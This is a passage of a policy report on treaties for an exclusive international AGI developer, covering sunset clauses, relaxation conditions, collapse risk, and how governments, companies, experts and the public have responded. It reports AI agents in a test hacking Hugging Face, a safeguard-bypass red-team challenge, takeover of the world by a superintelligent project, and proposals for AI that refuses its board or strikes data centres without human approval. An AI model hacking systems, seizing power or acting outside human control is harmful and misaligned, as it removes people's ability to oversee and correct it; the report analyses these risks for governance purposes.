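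| Safety finding | MAGIC: more capable systems only after proof of safety | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders | MAGIC builds nothing stronger |
| Safety finding | MIRI agreement | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The halt continues |
| Vote | Intelsat for AGI: amending the treaty | Two thirds of the votes | The existing terms continue |
| Handover | Intelsat for AGI: giving companies the intellectual property | Two thirds of the votes | The project keeps its models |
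| None | A treaty with no exit clause | All members together | The treaty continues |

### Dates, votes and handovers

The deadline for replacing MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought with permanent terms is five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. The 2045 date therefore matters only if AGI arrives after 2040. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not list the choice of experts as a major decision, so the United States could pick them by simple majority and influence when the five years began.

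The five years might also begin too late. A system that could automate AI research but could not do a plumber's job would not meet MacAskill's definition of AGI, so an intelligence explosion could be over before the five years started.

The draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms simply continued, the United States would keep its 52 per cent and would have little reason to compromise. If the treaty lapsed, the limits on training would lapse too, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. The United States could accept either result, so its partners would have a weak bargaining position. They would do better with a default that nobody liked, such as a stop to all larger training runs until the permanent terms took effect.

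A fixed end date works best when little depends on it. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired on schedule in 2002, after 50 years, and the wider European Community took over its assets. By then the same governments had been running both organisations for decades. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* are how long Miotti wants the prohibition to hold, but governments would still have to decide what to do afterwards.

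MacAskill's draft would also let members transfer the project's intellectual property to one or more companies with two thirds of the votes. The contractor that had built the models would be the obvious recipient, since its engineers would already know how to run them. But if the training limits stayed in force, a transfer to one company would replace the public monopoly with a private one, so members would also have to lift the limits to end the monopoly.

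A treaty with no exit clause would be difficult to leave lawfully. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the parties can end such a treaty if they all consent. A single member can normally withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also be a ground, and Finke thinks it might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Governments sometimes leave without a legal ground. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia left the UN in 1965 and returned the next year.

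### Deciding that AI is safe

Under the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, proving a design safe would let MAGIC build something more capable but would not end its monopoly, even though other developers could then copy the design. The 2023 draft treaty has a similar gap. It would let the agency lift the moratorium once it had good evidence that it could build superintelligence safely itself, but a company in a hurry might be less careful and fail to do the same.

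Finke's paper is the fullest study of such conditions. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, that a few outsiders could still develop weaker frontier AI, and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. It considers seven kinds of condition for raising the cap and rates them on four qualities:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it
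- respect for sovereignty
- verifiability
- precedent in earlier treaties

Finke thinks governments would value these qualities in that order but does not turn the ratings into numbers. A simple way to do so is to count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3:

score = 4 × accuracy + 3 × sovereignty + 2 × verifiability + precedent

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Score |
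|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
| Creation of a global project | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
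| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium | – |

The exact scores depend on arbitrary weights, but preparedness scores highest because it is the only condition that addresses the danger directly. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is hard to decide when there has been enough progress. Members could appoint a council of experts, but a government that worried mostly about jobs might reject the verdict of a council that worried mostly about extinction. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge solutions to specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems.

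Possible triggers for relaxing a treaty's limits include a mathematical proof that a system is safe, a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers, and a test in which a model withstands well-paid attackers who try to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one such test in which nobody got past a system's safeguards on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

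A record without accidents is easier to check, but governments would learn little from it about systems stronger than the ones they had allowed. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. Finke cites a database in which 211 of the 370 AI incidents counted in 2025 were attributed to malicious actors.

Scher and colleagues would lift MIRI's halt only once there were the globally monitored development project, an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the old limits. On that reading, ending the halt would create an exclusive developer, and governments would need a further agreement on how to end the monopoly.

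Finke doubts that governments would ever create a global project. It would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if it succeeded it could become more powerful than any single signatory. Few governments would want that, so a halt that depended on the project might never end. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also prolong the halt by refusing to join.

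This objection is serious for every design with an exclusive developer, but it applies to some states more than others. A country that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first may prefer a powerful body in which it has a vote. The project would most need the consent of the United States, which has the least reason to think that way.

### Five years, then agree or stop

Finke recommends ending the agreement after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrows the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.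 For AI, Finke would impose the limits at the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

The monopoly would end by default unless governments agreed to extend it. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to resume building could refuse every proposal and wait. Finke wants all the members to agree on the conditions so that they are neither too strict nor too lax, but would consider letting a smaller group of members decide. A rule that kept the limits in place during a deadlock would be safer, though fewer governments might sign up to it.

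Members could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made it necessary. Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre, which has taken about four months at the quickest, so the clause is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider. It would give them much less protection from each other, because a member that left would already have data centres. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

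A notice period can give other countries time to respond when one leaves an arms treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice from any country that wanted to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the treaty ended in December 1936, and Japan began building the largest battleships in history the following year. Its rivals had time to respond because a battleship takes years to build. A country leaving an AI treaty could finish a large training run in about the length of Finke's notice period.

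### How Intelsat changed hands

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his plan, replaced its temporary rules with permanent ones. The negotiators of 1964 wanted to start quickly, so they accepted terms that favoured the United States and put off the harder questions. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, the promise of a later renegotiation was largely a concession to Europe.

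Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement aimed for new terms by January 1970 and required the United States to convene the talks. These opened in February 1969 and involved three full conferences, a preparatory committee and a drafting group. Japan and Australia supplied the compromise that broke the deadlock. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed. Intelsat could keep operating because the interim terms stayed in force until the new ones were ready.

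The United States had begun with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent, but it accepted a cap of 40 per cent in the new agreement. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, handed that role to Intelsat's own management by 1979. Members could also set up separate satellite systems through an agreed procedure, which the interim terms had not allowed.

American negotiators had expected to lose influence and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could wait. The United States had already won the argument it cared about most, over what kind of satellite to use. It could also lose its majority without endangering its security, because its armed forces had their own satellites.

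Forethought concedes that AGI could differ from Intelsat. If American dominance grew during the interim period, the United States would have less reason to give up control when that period ended. The allies would lose bargaining power while they waited, whereas Intelsat's European members had gained from waiting. The Intelsat talks took four years from the first conference to the new agreement. On the same schedule, MacAskill's negotiators would have to start within a year of AGI to meet the five-year deadline.

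Intelsat was privatized in 2001. By then it had lost much of its market to domestic satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. With the Cold War over, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win friends abroad. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the new company kept serving poorer countries.

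The sale was fairly safe because Intelsat no longer had a valuable monopoly. An exclusive AI developer might reach the same point if safe methods spread and its models became ordinary products. But its members would be enforcing a ban on the kind of competition that weakened Intelsat, so they would have to decide to allow rivals before seeing how well they behaved.

### If the deal collapses first

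Many agreements break down before anyone decides to end them. The AI Futures Project considered this danger for Plan A in a supplement called "Deal Decline". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of failure after *t* years would be:

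1 − 0.52^(t/10)

The cumulative risk is 28 per cent over Finke's five years and 73 per cent over the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. The two agreements differ, and the risk would not really stay constant, but the calculation shows how hard it would be to sustain an agreement for 20 years.

Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country is complying but cannot give it a reason to keep complying as its leaders and relative power change. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and national laws that could survive a change of government.

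A late collapse could be worse than an early one, because more chips would have piled up by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how much worse, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the monopoly collapsed in 2033, the intelligence explosion that followed would therefore be 25 times faster than if it had collapsed in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year after a collapse in 2030 would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

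Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if a country breaks the deal, but Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but under Plan A a similar fear would discourage a country from punishing a violator, because it would lose its own data centres too. China would have particular reason to hesitate. Each side would keep the chips it had before the deal, so China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to only a tenth of it. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of their economies.

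Forethought leans towards the opposite strategy, at least at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and increases in computing power, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, there would be fewer chips for a sudden race. The main drawbacks are that secret projects can get hold of algorithms more easily than chips, and that larger models may be easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot read.

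An exclusive developer could pursue this strategy more easily than the many companies in Plan A, because it would not have to publish its algorithms. MacAskill favours the opposite approach, with much larger training runs. If his consortium broke up, the countries hosting its data centres would be left with the chips.

### When the developer is stronger than its members

All of these endings would work only if somebody could make the developer comply. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a case in which nobody could. Suppose the first project to build AGI solves alignment. Its governing board would then decide what the AGI values and whom it obeys. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. It could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed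 and prevent anyone else from catching up.

The project would then be a world government in practice. It might give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. A sunset clause would bind it only if other people could still enforce the clause.

Forethought does not claim that this will happen. Progress might be slow, or competitors might soon catch up. The danger depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. But the possibility of a fast, sustained and concentrated explosion is serious enough to affect how governments should design a treaty.

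An international project's monopoly would be harder for outsiders to end than a company's or a single country's. A company's own government could seize the company, and foreign governments could threaten war against a national project or cut off its chip-making equipment. A consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to such threats and would have fewer opponents outside it.

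Its members would therefore have to restrain each other. Forethought illustrates the benefit with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic control. If taking over required *n* of them to cooperate, the chance that all of them wanted it would be:

0.2ⁿ

For four leaders this comes to 0.16 per cent. But the model treats their ambitions as independent, and an offer to share permanent control of the world might tempt several leaders who would never have sought it alone. The model also assumes that the takeover needs all four, but a country with physical control of the data centres might not need the others.

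Forethought recommends an interim arrangement partly because people could design better permanent institutions later, with more thought and help from advanced AI. That is a good reason not to settle everything now, but postponing these decisions makes the timetable a concern. If the intelligence explosion took one year, negotiators working to MacAskill's deadline could spend up to four more years asking the most powerful organisation in history to accept limits.

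Kill switches and split keys would help only at the beginning, before the project could build replacement computers or copy its running models. Fixed voting shares would stop a country from gaining votes by rapidly increasing its population, which Forethought thinks might become possible after AGI. But votes would matter only as long as the people controlling the AI respected them.

Members could try to build the limit into the AI itself. MacAskill's draft already calls for constraints that would stop a model from being loyal to one person or country. The developer could go further and train its models to refuse the board's orders once its mandate expired. Forethought's dry tinder article describes a similar but more drastic idea, that reliable AI systems would bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. Both ideas depend on solving alignment and would transfer some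 authority from governments to machines. The board could also remove the constraint while it still controlled training, unless the treaty let outside inspectors check every new version.

A commenter on *AGI and World Government* rejects any such arrangement, arguing that people would remain in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after giving governments the means to prevent another one. That would end the monopoly, but the members would have to destroy an AGI they had spent trillions of dollars building and trust that nobody had kept a copy.

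The sunset would be much easier to enforce if it came before the developer gained a decisive advantage. The treaty could require members to approve the permanent terms before the project trained any system able to automate AI research, and could bar larger training runs until they did. The other founders would still have things the United States needed, such as chip-making equipment, and delay would hurt everyone. But the pause could not last indefinitely, because outsiders would be catching up. By the earlier estimate, training runs ten times larger than a rival's would give the consortium a lead of about two years, half the time the Intelsat negotiators needed.

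## How governments, companies, experts and the public have responded

An exclusive developer would need governments to agree to it, companies to stop their own frontier work, and voters to tolerate it. Its advocates cite support from all three groups, but people can want limits on AI, an inspection agency or a joint laboratory without wanting a monopoly. Supporting an exclusive developer means calling for both a joint developer and a ban on all others, and few people have done that apart from those who wrote the proposals.

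### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Miotti made the first real request to governments before the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asking them to commit to an international AI project. Miotti said the summit would be insufficient if governments endorsed voluntary measures, and adequate if they recognised the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit the scale of AI. To be excellent, it would have to produce concrete limits and a commitment to end the race to AGI.

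The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised more research and more summits but did not commit to limiting training or creating a joint laboratory. Several governments and leading companies also agreed to test new models before release. The summit was insufficient by Miotti's standard. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments, the kind of policy Miotti had rejected.

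In its 2023 interim report, the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts, suggested a joint AI research organization modeled on CERN but spread across many countries. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training, as well as a scientific panel and regular talks between governments. The experts also discussed an agency that could verify and enforce rules, but left it as an option for later if the risks grew.

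The UN has since set up the scientific panel. In September 2026 the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the warning, according to Aguirre, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Their declaration was probably the same initiative as that month's request for a UN watchdog. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

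Finland and Norway have no frontier AI company to close, so they would lose much less from an exclusive developer than the United States or China would. They still asked for human control of AI, not for a single laboratory to develop it. Aguirre thought the leaders' calls were too vague. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt AI that improves itself. Governments could do these things without a joint developer.

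### Washington's guardrails

At the UN that same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A few days later he persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact under which the companies would police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws but does not limit what anyone may build.

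Trump's tone had changed by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gave little further detail. If the guardrails became a limit that each country enforced on the other, they would resemble the MIRI agreement more than a consortium.

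One argument for working out the details of a consortium now is that governments might suddenly want one. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill suggests that a single event could transform political opinion and make an international project much more likely. The Hugging Face hack was a modest test of this idea. It alarmed governments and helped produce an accord, a declaration and some discussion of guardrails within a few months, but it did not lead any of them to propose a joint developer. A disaster that killed people might do so, though it might equally strengthen the case for a ban.

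The vocabulary has also become confusing. On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Early in October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which promotes the use of "Super Intelligence" in research. The term covers the AI that scientists already use, although the endorsement can sound like a plan to build superintelligence together.

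According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the signatories of the Kyoto declaration promised to give researchers more access to AI tools, data, computers and laboratories, try new ways of funding science, and support young researchers. They included six of the nine countries MacAskill wants as founders of Intelsat for AGI (the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Germany), but not Canada, Australia or the Netherlands. Most of MacAskill's coalition can therefore agree on some AI measures, but the declaration did not require any of them to close a company or share control of a model.

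The European Commission has shown more interest in a joint laboratory. In 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to pool Europe's AI research in a council modelled partly on CERN, and in 2025 she also compared a planned network of shared computing centres to CERN. Both plans would help European companies and scientists compete, but would not stop anyone from building frontier AI.

### China's objection to small clubs

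In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people had not intended and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan concluded that no country could manage such risks alone.

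Advocates of MAGIC could agree with much of that diagnosis. But jacquesthibs points out that Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing Yuan's complaints about other countries also pose a problem for a US-led consortium. The essay criticises states that unilaterally impose export controls and bypass the UN to form small clubs that exclude developing countries. Intelsat for AGI proposes a consortium that would begin with nine rich countries and cut off AI-related trade with any country that broke its rules.

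A broader consortium might address part of this complaint. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. A laboratory that shared its results with every member could narrow that gap.

But the remedies China favours leave little room for a monopoly, which would impose one rule on every country and start with the most sensitive subject, frontier development. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), a follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网, supports firm safety limits and human control. It also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

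### What the companies would accept

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders listed a joint government project as one way to coordinate the development of superintelligence. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* also favours a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". Defenders of a consortium could reply that many governments would share control of it, but it would still be the only developer.

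Altman and Brockman want all laboratories to accept the same limits on capability. According to Constantin, they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would not loosen as training became more efficient. But a model can get much better at solving problems through reinforcement learning or longer reasoning without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen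 to a laboratory that broke it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with China. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models capable of deception, which they could not do in 2023.

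In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he would not go further. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Anthropic's strategy also depends on having rivals, which an exclusive developer would not have. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a good safety practice, attracts staff because of it, and so pushes other companies to copy it.

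The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that even a temporary halt would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check on the others. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted this to apply to every company, including their own.

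Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to endorsing a joint developer. In 2023 he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see a CERN for AI safety research. In early 2025 he advocated a "CERN for AGI" and a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects. The monitoring body would have little purpose unless other projects continued, and Hassabis did not say that Google should close its own.

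In July 2026, Hassabis made the more modest proposal that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, should test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body based on this proposal. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, AFP reports. If a testing body provokes that reaction, smaller companies would probably fight a legal monopoly much harder.

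| Statement | What it supports | Who could still build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN declaration, September 2026 | Human control | Anyone who keeps AI under control |
| White House accord | Self-regulation and audits | Any company |
| Kyoto declaration | Access to AI for science | Any company or country |
| *Qiushi* essay and follow-up | Coordination through the UN, national choice | Each country, within safety limits |
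| OpenAI, November 2026 | Shared capability limits | Any laboratory within the limits |
| Amodei's essays | Evaluators and a slower pace | Any company that follows the rules |
| Hassabis's "CERN for AGI" | Joint research and monitoring | The joint project and, it seems, others |

None of these companies has offered in these statements to hand its frontier work to an international body. OpenAI came closest in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A new consortium would start without any models, so it would not qualify until it was close to building AGI. OpenAI would also decide whether the consortium's values were close enough to its own.

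Companies have made smaller sacrifices than a consortium would require. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Both intended to resume, and a permanent halt would cost their investors far more. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, some 26 times the estimated $53 billion value of its computing power. Compensating the owners for their chips would cover only a small part of what they stood to lose. The proposal in Intelsat for AGI would be easier to accept for a company that expected to win the contract to build the consortium's models, but companies that lost the bid would still have to stop developing their own frontier models.

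### What experts thought of pooling the chips

In late 2023, the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked about something close to an exclusive developer. Participants answered an online questionnaire, known as a "real-time Delphi", and could read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the project's report on the study, defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people.

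A total of 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. The organisers recruited them through their own branches and contacts, and wanted lawyers, diplomats, politicians and ethicists as well as AI specialists. The results therefore show the views of an interested and varied group rather than those of AI experts in general.

In answer to one question, 180 people rated how effective it would be to put all the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with a treaty giving every member the same rights of access. Of these, 75 rated the idea's effectiveness high or very high, 41 rated it 50/50, and 64 rated it low or very low. The table compares this model with the other four, using percentages calculated from the number of answers.

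| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, sharing some work with other agencies | 46% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

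Pooling the chips was the most divisive of the five models. It ranked fourth by share of favourable ratings but received the most unfavourable ones. Its supporters outnumbered its opponents by only six percentage points, compared with at least 15 for every other model.

Even the 42 per cent did not necessarily endorse an exclusive developer. The question was about who would supervise the chips, and several countries or companies could have used the same centres to train competing models. It was also about whether the arrangement would be effective, and someone might think a monopoly effective but undesirable.

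Several objections in the comments also apply to a consortium. One participant feared that the centres would lead to a monopoly and privileges for a few companies. Another thought the centres would attract so many hackers that the UN would need the best cybersecurity on Earth. The same participant thought companies would lose the profits that pay for AGI research. A third argued that the treaty would be impossible to enforce because anyone with a good gaming computer could develop AI. Frontier training in 2023 required far more than a gaming computer, but the claim becomes more accurate as training gets cheaper.

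The study's two most popular models were broad international bodies, which MacAskill considers less practical than a US-led coalition. In Forethought's comparison, a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would also be harder to establish, make more concessions to authoritarian countries and risk deadlock in the Security Council. The United States might not join a broad body, so supporters of an exclusive developer have to choose between US participation and a model that more people might consider fair.

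In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The survey concentrated on forecasts and risks, so it cannot show whether worried researchers would want a single developer, a ban or better regulation.

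Some designers of centralised systems have become more cautious about them. MacAskill is now more hesitant about the consortium he proposed, and Miotti now prioritises a ban. Scher and colleagues moved away from an earlier plan for a highly centralised international authority and left most verification to leading member states.

### Polls about watchdogs and bans

Advocates can point to much stronger support among the public, but for other policies. *Taking control* cites YouGov polls from 2023 for two groups that campaign for stricter rules, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in the United States and ControlAI in Britain. Miotti combines their headline results:

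- 83 per cent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event
- 82 per cent preferred to slow down its development
- 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate it
- 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI
- 74 per cent thought policy should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities"

None of these results is about a monopoly developer. The first three concern risk, pace and trust, and someone who distrusts technology executives may distrust an international organisation just as much. The watchdog in the fourth would inspect AI rather than develop it. The fifth is the closest to a ban, and taken literally it would also stop a consortium from building superintelligence.

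Later polls have asked more precise questions about regulation. In 2024, University of Maryland researchers showed Americans arguments for and against several policies before asking for their views. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects. This is better evidence than a poll that presents only one side, but it also concerns oversight rather than an exclusive right to develop frontier AI.

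In January 2025, a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 87 per cent of Britons would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent would support outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. These answers are at least as consistent with support for prohibition as with support for a consortium, and people who wanted proof first did not have to say who should build the AI afterwards.

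Pollsters asking about an exclusive developer would have to explain that one international body would build the most powerful AI and that companies in the respondent's own country would have to stop building it. They would also have to say who controlled the body, because a British voter who liked the idea of a neutral laboratory in Singapore might feel differently about a consortium in which the United States held 52 per cent of the shares.
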